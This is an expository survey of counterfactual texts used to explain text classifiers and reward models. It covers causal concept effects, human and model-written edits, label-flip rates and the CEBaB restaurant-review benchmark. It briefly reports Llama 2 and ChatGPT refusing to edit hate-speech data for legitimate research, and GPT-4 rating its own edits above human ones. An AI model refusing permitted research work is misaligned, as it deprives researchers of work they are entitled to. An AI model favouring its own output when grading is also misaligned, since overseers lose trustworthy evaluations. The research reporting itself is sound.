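# Human-written and model-generated counterfactuals as ground truth for explaining text classifiers

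## What a counterfactual text is and why its author matters

A counterfactual text is a version of an existing text as it would have been if one property had been different, with everything that does not depend on that property unchanged. Researchers use such texts to explain models that process text. For example, they may want to know how much a review's tone affects a classifier's output, or whether a model that grades chatbot answers simply gives higher scores to long ones. The obvious way to find out is to score the original text and a version in which only the tone or length differs, then subtract one score from the other. Most of what can go wrong with this method follows from the fact that a person or a model has to write the second version.

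### Classifiers and reward models

A text classifier is a function that takes a text and returns numbers, usually one probability for each class. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that grades the response. Developers use the grade to train language models or to pick the best of several outputs. They train the reward model itself on preference data: pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the grades to the judge's choices through

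$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(p, y_1) - r(p, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *p* is the prompt and *r* the reward. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preference, a gap of two points to 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. The difference between two rewards for the same prompt does mean something, which suits the study of effects, since effects are differences.

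Reward models and text classifiers are closely related. Engineers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model, using much the same software as for a classifier, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) explicitly describes the result as a text classifier. Classifiers can also serve as reward models. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary sentiment classifier as a "reward model" when they needed one that should respond to sentiment and little else. Below, *f* is the model being explained, whether a classifier or a reward model, and *f(x)* is its output on a text *x*.

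### Why averages mislead

The easiest way to measure a concept's effect is to take a collection of labelled texts and subtract the model's average output on those without the concept from its average on those with it. But concepts usually occur alongside other features that can also affect the output. Reber and colleagues consider a hypothetical collection in which very negative reviews also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in average reward then combines the effect of sentiment with the effects of spelling and formatting, and it can be large even for a reward model that ignores sentiment. Collecting more reviews of the same sort makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

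Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) showed the problem with a simple example in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar left the prediction unchanged, so the true effect of colour was zero. But if the two classes are equally large and the network makes no mistakes, it outputs "vertical" for 90% of the green bars and 10% of the red ones, so comparing the averages gives colour an effect of 0.8. TCAV, an established explanation method that looks for concepts as directions in a network's internal activity, was also wrong, giving colour an importance of 1.0.

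The entanglement is harder to see in text. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) ask how much adjectives affect a classifier that judges the sentiment of political news. A liberal commentator will use different adjectives for a conservative politician than for an ally, but will also bring up different topics. Comparing articles with and without positive adjectives therefore partly means comparing articles about different people.

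### Individual and average effects

The remedy is to change the concept and leave the rest of the situation alone. Causal inference has a notation for this: *do(C = c′)* stands for setting concept *C* to the value *c′* from outside, as opposed to selecting texts that happen to have that value. Goyal and colleagues used it to define the average concept effect, abbreviated CaCE:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c)\big]$$

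Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people edited, added a version for a single text, the individual concept effect or ICaCE:

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=c'),\, U=u\big] - f(x)$$

Here *u* is the state of affairs that produced the text *x*, for instance one diner's evening at one restaurant. The expectation is there because the same evening, with worse food, could have led to more than one wording of the complaint. In practice researchers replace the expectation with a single written text $\tilde{x}$ and compute

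$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}} = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{CaCE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\tilde{x}_i) - f(x_i)\big)$$

The hats mark estimates. For a classifier with several classes, the effect is a list with one number per class. If the probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3). Feder and colleagues sum the absolute values, which gives 0.6 here.

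The table illustrates the arithmetic with texts from a toy review example by Abraham and colleagues. The scores are invented and represent the output of a classifier that predicts a rating between one and five stars.

| Concept changed | Text | Invented score | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 3.6 | |
| Food, positive to negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2.1 | −1.5 |
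| Ambiance, positive to negative | Excellent lobster, but lousy decor and rude waiter. | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| Service, negative to positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 4.7 | +1.1 |

For this review, changing the food from good to bad lowers the rating by 1.5 stars. If the same change lowered the ratings of two other reviews by 0.9 and 0.6 stars, the average effect over the three would be −1.0. The average depends on which texts are included, so Reber and colleagues compute separate averages for responses that originally have an attribute and those that don't, and warn that the two can differ substantially.

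### Where the uncertainty lies

Both scores in the subtraction can be computed directly, because the explained model is a program that anyone with access can run on any text, real or made up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a reward model scores a prompt and response in one pass through the network. Goyal and colleagues drew a diagram in which a thick arrow leads from the input to the classifier's output, because researchers have access to that mechanism. Thin arrows lead from the concepts to the input, because researchers only partly know the real-world process that connects them.

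All the uncertainty about an individual effect therefore sits in one question: is the second text the right one? Write $x^*$ for the right text and $\tilde{x}$ for the text that somebody actually wrote. Then

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \underbrace{f(x^*) - f(x)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{f(\tilde{x}) - f(x^*)}_{\text{error of the edit}}$$

Suppose the table's food edit is the right text, but a second editor with the same instruction writes "Terrible lobster, decent decor, but rude waiter". With an invented score of 1.8 for this text, the measured effect grows from −1.5 to −1.8. The extra 0.3 comes from the weaker praise of the decor, an off-target change unrelated to food.

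The size of the error depends on both the edit and the model being explained. A classifier that ignored decor would give both versions the same score, so the same edit can work well for one model and mislead about another. It also matters whether the errors lean in one direction. If editors sometimes describe the decor more warmly and sometimes more coolly, the errors will mostly cancel out over a large collection. But Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a response, whatever the instruction. The average then includes a bonus for clean spelling, no matter how many responses go into it.

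Nobody can measure the error term directly, because that would require the true counterfactual, and anyone who had it would not need the edit. The true counterfactual cannot be obtained. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that it requires the complete process that generated the original text. For a restaurant review, this would include everything about the diner that shaped the wording.

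For some concepts, a correct counterfactual text may not exist. The definition of a concept's average effect assumes that one can change the concept while leaving all others as they are, and Goyal and colleagues concede that this may fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. Replacing one politician with another in a news article also changes which topics are plausible. Similarly, an editor can hardly double the length of an answer without adding information, repetition or padding, and a reward model may respond to any of these.

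### Confounders, mediators and two kinds of effect

Keeping "everything else" the same leaves a choice open, because some of the other things in a text depend on the concept. Suppose a classifier rates job applicants by reading their personal statements, and that gender influences education and work experience, and all three affect what the statement says. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds one of its datasets around a more detailed version of this example.

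When we measure how education affects the rating, gender is a *confounder* because it influences both education and other parts of the text. The counterfactual statement must keep gender the same. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of education and gender, as the comparison of averages did.

If the question is how gender moves the rating, education and work experience are *mediators*. They lie on the path from gender to the text, and here there are two defensible counterfactuals. The first is the statement this applicant would have written had she been a man, with whatever education and career that man would have had. The change in rating between the original and this text is the *total effect*. The second keeps her actual education and career and alters only the signs of gender, such as a name or a mention of a women's sports team. That gives the *direct effect*. With *g* for gender,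 *m* for the mediators at their actual values and *m′* for the values they would have taken under the other gender *g′*,

$$\text{total} = f(g', m') - f(g, m), \qquad \text{direct} = f(g', m) - f(g, m)$$

Suppose the original statement gets 0.50, the version with only the signs of gender altered gets 0.52, and the version that also has a different career gets 0.61 (invented numbers). The direct effect is 0.02 and the total effect is 0.11, and each is the correct answer to a different question. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses hiring as a standard example of the direct effect, where a court wants to know whether the employer would have acted differently if the applicant's sex had been different but everything else, including qualifications, had been the same. Someone who wants to know how the ratings would shift if the world treated men and women differently needs the total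 effect.

An editor's instructions determine, often implicitly, whether a study measures the direct or the total effect. Reber and colleagues define their ideal pair of responses as identical in every aspect except the attribute, and tell the language model to change nothing else, which suggests a direct effect. Gat and colleagues tell it to hold the confounders fixed and let the mediators vary, and hold the mediators fixed too only when they want the direct effect. Toker and colleagues let the mediators vary. A careful minimal edit can therefore measure the direct effect exactly and still be badly wrong as a measure of the total effect. In the lobster review, the two effects are the same as long as the quality of the food doesn't affect how the waiter behaves.

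### Who writes the second text

Studies use three kinds of counterfactual text. For a human edit, a person rewrites the original to meet a given goal, such as making the food sound bad. For a model rewrite, a language model does the same task. A structural counterfactual comes from an artificial process whose every rule and random input the researchers know, so they can change one concept, keep the random inputs the same and generate the text again.

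Any of the three can serve as the reference counterfactual, the text a study treats as correct when it scores other methods. The choice matters because the reference also reflects its author's habits. If people who edit a review to make the food sound bad also tend to tone down its praise of the decor, a benchmark built on their edits will include that change in the measured effect of food. A model-generated rewrite that also tones down the praise of the decor will then score better than one that leaves it alone.

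### Flipping a class and changing a concept

Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" for a different kind of edit, one meant to change the text's class. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) defines a counterfactual as a minimally altered input that gets a different outcome from the classifier. The search for an edit therefore continues until the explained model's output changes. In other work, the class is the label a person would give. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised pairs of sentences so that the correct label changed, and one sentence could then appear under two labels depending on its partner. *CORE* (2022) uses the language model GPT-3 to generate label-flipped examples as additional training data.

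An edit that targets one concept is made regardless of how the explained model's output responds. The output may change a lot or not at all, and if it does not change, the measured effect is zero. A search that stops only when the classifier changes its answer can never find a zero effect, so it cannot estimate a concept's average effect. Such a search also does not specify which concept should change. To turn the lobster review from favourable to unfavourable, an editor might make the food, the decor or both sound worse, and all three versions would count as successes.

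Flipping a label and changing a concept are the same edit when the class is itself the concept of interest. Rewriting a negative film review as a positive one flips the label for a sentiment classifier and changes one concept for a reward model. Even then, the label-flip rate, the share of edits that reach the intended class, is not enough to estimate the concept's effect. It measures how often the sentiment changed, but not whether the spelling, length and level of detail stayed the same.

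## Edits that flip a label: people and models compared on reviews, inference pairs and hateful posts

Most of the people who first collected counterfactual texts wanted training data, and the label-flip rate is a natural measure for that purpose. A classifier trained on both an unfavourable film review and a favourable version of it should learn what makes a review favourable rather than rely on the genre or the cast. This work produced the first large sets of human edits and, later, the first direct comparisons of human and model editors.

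### The first human-edited sets

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton recruited crowd workers to edit texts from two standard datasets. IMDb holds film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI holds pairs of short sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

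The workers received a text and a target label. They had to revise the text so that the target label became correct, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For a sentence pair, they rewrote only one sentence. For example, given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker rewrote the hypothesis "Students are indoors" as "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction.

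Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, three more workers voted on each label, which removed about 9% of the data. That left 2,440 reviews with one revision each and 9,064 revised pairs. *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper on training with such data, reports four revised pairs for each of 2,266 originals.

The revisions showed how much classifiers relied on shortcuts. An LSTM (a neural network that reads text word by word) trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. When trained on revised reviews instead, it scored 62.5% on originals and 89.1% on revised ones. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised ones. BERT, a larger pretrained network, did better on the revised film reviews, but its accuracy fell by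 more than 30 points on SNLI pairs with a revised premise.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, the creators of each dataset, to edit test examples slightly in ways that typically change the correct label. The experts did this without looking at any model's output. A contrast set is the resulting cluster of near-identical texts, and a model passes only if it labels every text in the cluster correctly. About a week of one person's work yielded roughly 1,000 examples for many of the ten datasets. The accuracy of leading models fell by as much as 25% on the contrast sets.

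Gardner and colleagues considered automating the edits but decided against it. They argued that editing a text so that its label changes mostly requires a model that can already do the task. That was a good reason to pay people in 2020, but it became much weaker once language models could do the tasks themselves.

### What people do when they edit

Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, which let them check how far two people agree when given the same text and instructions. Both workers edited only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had edited. The figure was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and 16.2% for the longest reviews. The published set contains one approved revision of each review, chosen at random. Each of these reference counterfactuals is therefore one of several acceptable answers, and another editor would probably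 have changed different words.

The workers' methods varied too. Some swapped adjectives or changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Others put the original praise in scare quotes to make it sarcastic, or recast a fact as a hope by changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Sarcasm changes the reviewer's tone as well as the sentiment. This hardly matters for training data, but it is an unwanted change when the edits are used to measure the effect of sentiment.

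Human editors also reuse a small set of words. *CORE* measures how strongly single words predict the label in a set of reviews and their edits, using a z-score that grows as a word's association with one label exceeds chance. "Great" scored 19.4 and "bad" 16.9 with human edits, compared with 11.2 and 10.5 with the GPT-3 edits from *CORE*. The scores differ because the *CORE* method first retrieves real sentences of the opposite sentiment, then gives GPT-3 words from them to use in the edit.

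A second experiment in *CORE* concerns negation and antonyms. People edited 200 inference examples with and without retrieved sentences as inspiration. For the hypothesis "You rarely call on the phone, nor webcam", an unaided editor wrote "You always call or webcam", while an editor with retrieved sentences wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!" The aided edits were more varied and relied less on negation. Some of this difference may come from the editors themselves, because computer science graduate students took over the aided condition after crowd workers produced poor edits with the retrieved sentences.

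Other findings also suggest that revised texts are a distinct kind of writing. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) found that revised IMDb reviews use distinctively different language from the originals. In the LSTM results, a network trained and tested on revisions did almost ten points better than one trained and tested on originals, as one would expect if editors signal sentiment more plainly than reviewers do.

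How serious these habits are depends on how the edits are used. Stock antonyms are a fault in training data because a classifier can learn to spot them. For measuring a concept's effect, a stock antonym in the right place may be better than an inventive new sentence because it changes less of the text. Strong wording is a problem for measurement, though, because it can make the change in sentiment too large. If an edit turns a mildly disappointed reviewer into an ecstatic one, the measured effect reflects a bigger change than a move from mildly negative to mildly positive.

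### Sexism and hate speech: people against three models

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could replace people in writing counterfactuals for classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. They reused edits from earlier projects, in which people had made minimal changes to flip the label, and generated edits with three models for comparison. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 built for counterfactuals, with control codes for types of change such as negation or word replacement. Flan-T5 is an open instruction-following model, used here in its version with 0.8 billion parameters. The third model was ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5.

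Polyjuice often returned nothing for an original text, Flan-T5 sometimes returned the text unchanged, and ChatGPT sometimes gave a stock refusal. The sexism data contain only edits from sexist to not sexist, while the hate speech data contain edits in both directions.

| Editor | Sexist texts with an edit | Hate speech data with an edit | Average edit in tokens, sexism | Average edit in tokens, hate speech |
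|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 648 of 1,244 (52%) | 12,262 of 12,262 (100%) | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Polyjuice | 691 (56%) | 6,658 (54%) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 1,141 (92%) | 11,195 (91%) | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT | 1,242 (99.8%) | 12,088 (99%) | 11.6 | 14.5 |

Human coverage for sexism is low partly because the earlier projects had people check the human edits and remove invalid ones. Sen and colleagues did not check the model edits before training and assumed that each had the opposite label. They wanted to see what a pipeline without human labour would produce, but as a result the experiment compares checked human edits with unchecked model edits.

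Sen and colleagues trained every classifier on the same number of texts so that differences in coverage would not determine the result. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The main classifier was RoBERTa, a pretrained network similar to BERT, and they averaged results over five training runs. They tested on data from other sources (three datasets for sexism and four for hate speech) and on HateCheck, a suite of purpose-built test cases.

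For hate speech, classifiers trained on human edits did best on outside data, followed by those trained on ChatGPT edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and model edits did best. Classifiers trained on Polyjuice or Flan-T5 edits did poorly on both tasks. On test data from the same source as the training data, classifiers trained with human edits did worse than those trained on originals alone.

To find the reason, two members of Sen's team labelled 100 edits per model and task by hand, without seeing the originals. They found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had failed to flip the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 together must have failed about 79% and 84% of the time. One Flan-T5 edit turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into the claim that men are less willing, which is equally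 a generalisation about the sexes. Such edits are labelled as not sexist in the training data, so they teach the classifier something false.

A statistical analysis by Sen and colleagues supports this account. They measured how much each text helps a trained classifier predict the label assigned to it, a score that is often negative for mislabelled examples. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 edits scored well below human edits for both sexism and hate speech. ChatGPT edits scored about the same as human edits for sexism and slightly higher for hate speech.

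Failed flips probably also explain much of the gap between ChatGPT and people, since ChatGPT fell further behind on hate speech, where it failed three times as often. Removing ChatGPT's failures and training again would test this directly. Without that test, the size of ChatGPT's edits could also explain the gap. It changed over twice as many tokens as people did on hate speech and nearly five times as many on sexism. For example, it rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" as "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", which removes the dislike as well as the sexism.

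### GPT-3 with a filter

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, came to a more favourable view of model edits, on inference pairs. Their method assumes that most raw edits will be bad. A parser splits the premise into phrases, and GPT-3 replaces each phrase in turn with something that should produce the target label, which gives many candidates per premise. Simple rules then discard candidates that copy the prompt, repeat the other sentence or use negation as a shortcut. Finally, a separate classifier, trained for inference, computes

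$$\Delta_{l'} = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H)$$

where *P* and *P′* are the original and edited premise, *H* is the hypothesis and *l′* the target label. Only edits that raise the probability of the target label by a large margin survive.

Crowd workers labelled 510 randomly sampled examples, three workers per example, without seeing the originals. By majority vote, 83.14% of the filtered GPT-3 edits had the intended label, compared with 82.55% of the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues' set. Chen and colleagues rely on this comparison when they state that their data are better than human edits at flipping labels.

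The lead is too small to support that conclusion. With a few hundred labelled examples, sampling error alone is larger than 0.6 points. The order also depends on how the six directions of change are averaged, since weighting them equally puts people ahead, at 82.5% against 81.9% for GPT-3. The individual directions are more informative. GPT-3 did much better than people at turning contradiction into entailment (92.4% against 82.3%) and clearly worse when the target was contradiction (78.5% against 86.4% from entailment, and 76.2% against 86.1% from neutral). Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 tends to add varied detail, which makes a hypothesis uncertain where it should be false, while people use a blunt negation. *CORE* counts that habit as a fault, but it makes human contradictions more reliable.

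Models trained on the filtered edits beat those trained on the human ones on nine of ten outside tests. But *DISCO* supplied about 65,000 additional examples and the human set about 8,300, so quantity may account for much of the advantage. Sen and colleagues had kept the number of examples equal. Producing edits cheaply with a model is useful for training, but it is little evidence of the quality of any single edit.

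### Six models on three tasks

*Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) concluded that models produce satisfactory counterfactuals in most cases but are weaker on complex tasks such as identifying relations between entities. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) noted that the earlier paper did not compare the models' edits with human ones, and they made that comparison. They used Kaushik and colleagues' edits of IMDb and SNLI, Gardner and colleagues' expert edits of IMDb reviews, and the same human-edited hate speech data as Sen and colleagues. They gave each model the most similar human edit as an example, then asked it to find the words that determine the label, choose replacements and insert them.

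The table shows the percentage of edits that a trained classifier assigned to the target label. The edit size, in brackets, is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements divided by the length of the original.

| Editor | Film reviews | Inference, premise edited | Inference, hypothesis edited | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7 (0.14) | 59.1 (0.17) | 79.8 (0.19) | 87.4 (0.31) |
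| GPT-3.5 | 79.5 (0.16) | 35.5 (0.15) | 41.5 (0.19) | 54.1 (0.16) |
| GPT-4 | 94.0 (0.29) | 57.1 (0.28) | 65.9 (0.21) | 76.5 (0.49) |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.3 (0.64) | 41.0 (0.36) | 38.6 (0.28) | refused |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.5 (1.37) | 41.1 (0.21) | 46.6 (0.23) | refused |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1 (1.06) | 37.7 (0.36) | 44.1 (0.46) | 67.4 (0.69) |
| Mistral 56B | 95.5 (0.57) | 27.5 (0.23) | 31.6 (0.21) | 70.3 (0.56) |

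On film reviews, four of the six models flipped more labels than the crowd workers and more than the experts, who reached 81.2%, but these models made far larger edits. Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B had edit sizes above 1, which means they made more token changes than the original has tokens and in effect wrote a new review. GPT-3.5 kept its edits as small as people's and flipped fewer labels. On the inference pairs and hate speech, no model matched people.

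The models had little trouble writing fluently. Nguyen and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model (here GPT-2) can easily predict each next word. Crowd workers' reviews scored 48.0, GPT-4's 49.1 and Llama 2 70B's 33.9. Smoother prose is not a merit if the original was rough, and a reward model might respond to the polish.

Some models failed by copying the other sentence in the pair to turn a contradiction into an entailment, since any sentence entails itself. Such copies made up as much as 4.3% of a model's inference edits. Other models negated every detail. Llama 2, for example, changed men with fake carrot noses, top hats, sunglasses and fur coats into women with real carrot noses and no top hats, sunglasses or fur coats.

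Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the edits for correct label, unnecessary changes and realism. It graded its own edits higher than human ones on every task. The researchers checked 14 reviews where GPT-4 had rated its own edit above an expert's on all three criteria, and disagreed with its ratings on 12. GPT-4's edits made needless changes, and they altered or dropped passages about torture or sex that were unrelated to the reviewer's verdict. Because these errors tend in the same direction, averaging over many reviews would not cancel them out, and a classifier that reacts to violent content would appear to react to sentiment.

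### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different edits. Chen and colleagues report the flip rate only for edits that had already passed a filter for flipping, while Sen and colleagues report it for all the model's edits. On hate speech, Sen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used unfiltered GPT-3.5 edits of the same data and found similar rates of successful flips, 58% by hand count and 54% by classifier.

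Results also depend on the task. An editor can change sentiment by replacing individual words, whereas an inference label depends on the relation between two sentences. Hate speech is a particular problem because developers have trained these models not to write it. Llama 2 produced no usable edits for that task, and ChatGPT refused some of Sen and colleagues' requests with stock replies.

Newer models flip more labels, at least within one family. The flip rate for edited hypotheses rose from 41.5% with GPT-3.5 to 65.9% with GPT-4. The average edit to a film review also nearly doubled in size, from 0.16 to 0.29, so a stronger model does not necessarily edit more carefully. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their flip rates are a poor guide to what current models achieve, and each new generation needs to be tested again for needless changes.

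The last source of disagreement is who or what judges whether a label flipped. Three groups of researchers have checked the labels on Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits. Every published pair had passed the original validation, which amounts to a flip rate of 100%. The rate was 83% when Chen and colleagues used crowd workers. When Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier, it was 59% for edited premises and 80% for edited hypotheses. The samples differ somewhat, but the gap of up to 41 points between judges is far larger than most differences between editors that these studies report.

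### Who decides that a label has flipped

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the judges used to decide whether an edit has changed a text's label. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news items, film reviews and SNLI pairs, using two prompting methods. Fifteen models and 90 native English speakers then judged whether the labels had changed. Together, the speakers judged 45 edits for each combination of editing model, prompting method and dataset, with at least two people judging each edit.

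The next table gives the flip rates, in percent, for one editor (Qwen2.5-7B) and one prompting method, in which the model picks out key words and then edits around them. The model judges' rates are calculated from the published differences between judges and people.

| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | Inference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the editor itself | 59.6 | 85.8 | 55.8 |
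| Qwen2.5-72B, same family | 61.2 | 84.6 | 65.2 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 35.4 | 85.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-Large, unrelated | 31.4 | 84.0 | 61.8 |

If the human judgments are right, the model judges are too strict on news and inference pairs and too generous on reviews, so no constant correction would fix them. With 45 texts per cell, the human figures for news and reviews are uncertain by 12 to 14 points either way, which is too little to explain the gaps between the human and model figures.

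Across all combinations, Wang and colleagues counted how often each type of judge came closest to the human rate and how often it was furthest away. Judges from an unrelated family without training on the dataset did best, coming closest 2.17 times for every time they were furthest away. Judges trained on the dataset had a ratio of only 0.54, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. BERT, for example, classified 95% of the original news items correctly. Accuracy on natural texts evidently does not carry over to half-converted ones. Even the best judge differed from the human rate by 22.78 points on average, and Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic pipelines still need people.

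One of their examples shows why the task is hard. To turn a baseball report into business news, Llama 3 70B had the pitcher Randy Johnson strike out "14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and moved the game to the "National Exchange". Readers who know Johnson will see a mangled sports story, but others may go by the financial vocabulary and label it business. The text has no correct label, so it is better to conclude that the edit failed to produce a coherent text.

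The human figures may also be unreliable. People found a changed label in 100% of the inference pairs for all five editors and both methods, yet two annotators of the same text agreed only moderately across the study (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Chen and colleagues' crowd workers found some change of label in 88% of human edits and 93% of filtered GPT-3 edits. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed their participants. If so, the models' lower rates on this task may be more accurate than the human ones.

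### Models that edit to explain their own answers

In all these experiments, the target was the label a person would give. Counterfactuals can also be used to have a model explain its own predictions. After classifying a review as negative, the model writes a version that it would have classified as positive. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) call such versions self-generated counterfactual explanations and have designed tests of how well language models produce them.

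The editing model should classify the edited text here, because the explanation is a claim about that model's behaviour. This can be tested by giving it the text in a fresh conversation and seeing whether its answer changes. Wang and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how often it would, since each model also classified its own edits. With the keyword method, the five models gave their own edits a new label in 70% to 89% of cases for film reviews, 60% to 73% for news and 56% to 84% for inference pairs. The estimate is rough because it starts from the dataset's label rather than the model's first answer. Even so, when a model edited a text specifically to change its label, it often classified the result as unchanged.

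When the answer does change, the explanation passes a test of self-prediction, because the model's edit was enough to change its output. This doesn't measure the effect of a single concept, since the edit may have changed several things at once.

### From flips to concept effects

Suppose a researcher uses edits like these to estimate how much sentiment or hatefulness moves a classifier's output. Let *q* be the share of edits that really change the concept, *τ* the average effect of that change, and *b* the average effect of everything else the editor altered. If failed edits leave the concept as it was, and if success has nothing to do with the size of the effect, then

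$$\text{measured average effect} = q\,\tau + b$$

Edits that fail to flip the label pull the estimated effect towards zero. If hatefulness lowers a score by 0.80 and edits succeed 58% of the time, as ChatGPT's did for hate speech, the measured drop would be only 0.46, even with no off-target changes. Dividing by the success rate, *q*, could correct this, but only if the value of *q* is reliable. For Qwen2.5-7B's news edits, the judges' estimates of *q* range from 31% to 80%, so a measured effect of 0.25 would be corrected to about 0.8 with the lowest estimate and about 0.3 with the highest.

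The flip rate contains no information about *b*. One *CORE* edit started from the review "Long, boring, blasphemous. Never have I been so glad to see ending credits ..." The edited version calls the film perfect, mentions "clean memories", and drops the credits and the joke, yet it counts as a flip like any other. Measuring edit size would catch this case but miss a small edit in the wrong place. For example, deleting one sentence about torture from a long review is a small edit, but it may change a classifier's output a great deal.

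Usefulness for training is an even weaker guide, because flawed edits can make good training data. About 40% of the edits from *CORE* had the wrong label when checked by hand. Yet training on 1,700 *CORE* edits improved a film review classifier more on three outside datasets than training on the same number of clean human edits. On SST-2, another set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.8% with *CORE* edits and to 88.2% with human edits. Human edits were the better training data only on test sets made of human edits. The variety of the *CORE* edits apparently made up for their wrong labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that failed flips are what limits model edits. Both could be true if a classifier tolerates wrong labels up to some share, since Polyjuice and Flan-T5 failed about twice as often.

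The mismatch between flip rate and training value is even clearer in Nguyen and colleagues' film review results. Among the six models, Llama 2 7B had the lowest flip rate, but training on its edits gave the highest accuracy on crowd workers' edits (95.3%). Mistral 56B had the highest flip rate, and training on its edits gave the lowest accuracy (93.4%). These differences are small relative to the variation between training runs, but they do not support the idea that flip rate predicts training value. Smaller edits tended to go with better training results on all three tasks.

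Gardner and colleagues wrote that their contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that the sets can reveal that a model is wrong near a given text but cannot confirm that it is right. Flip rates have the same limitation when used to judge editors. A low rate is enough to reject a set of edits as a reference for concept effects, but a high rate leaves *b* unknown. To estimate *b*, someone has to name the concept in advance and check what else changed. People did this for *CEBaB* when they edited restaurant reviews one aspect at a time, and human auditors can do it with rewrites that an automatic filter has accepted.

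## Restaurant reviews edited by people: the CEBaB benchmark

For *CEBaB*, Abraham and colleagues told each editor to change one specified aspect of the restaurant visit described in a review and keep everything else the same. By contrast, people who edit a text to flip its label can change whatever they like. The researchers then used the edited reviews as reference counterfactuals to score explanation methods.

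### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

The originals are short reviews of 1,084 American restaurants from OpenTable, a booking site. According to the datasheet by Abraham and colleagues, team member Christopher Potts downloaded the reviews in 2010, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk edited and labelled them between 31 January and 24 February 2022. Diners had given one or two stars in 1,451 of the 2,299 reviews, so the sample leans negative. The workers wrote 12,790 edited versions, between five and six per review, which brought the total to 15,089 texts.

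The dataset has four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means the review expresses no view on it. In the editing phase, a worker edited a review to meet a goal, such as making it negative about the food or hiding the diner's opinion of the service. In the validation phase, five workers judged whether a text was positive, negative or unclear about a concept. In the rating phase, five workers gave the whole text one to five stars. A label or rating counts as the majority if at least three of the five workers chose it.

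For example, one original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." An editor asked to make the review positive about the food changed "average" to "above average". All five validators then labeled the food as positive, and the majority rating rose from two stars to three.

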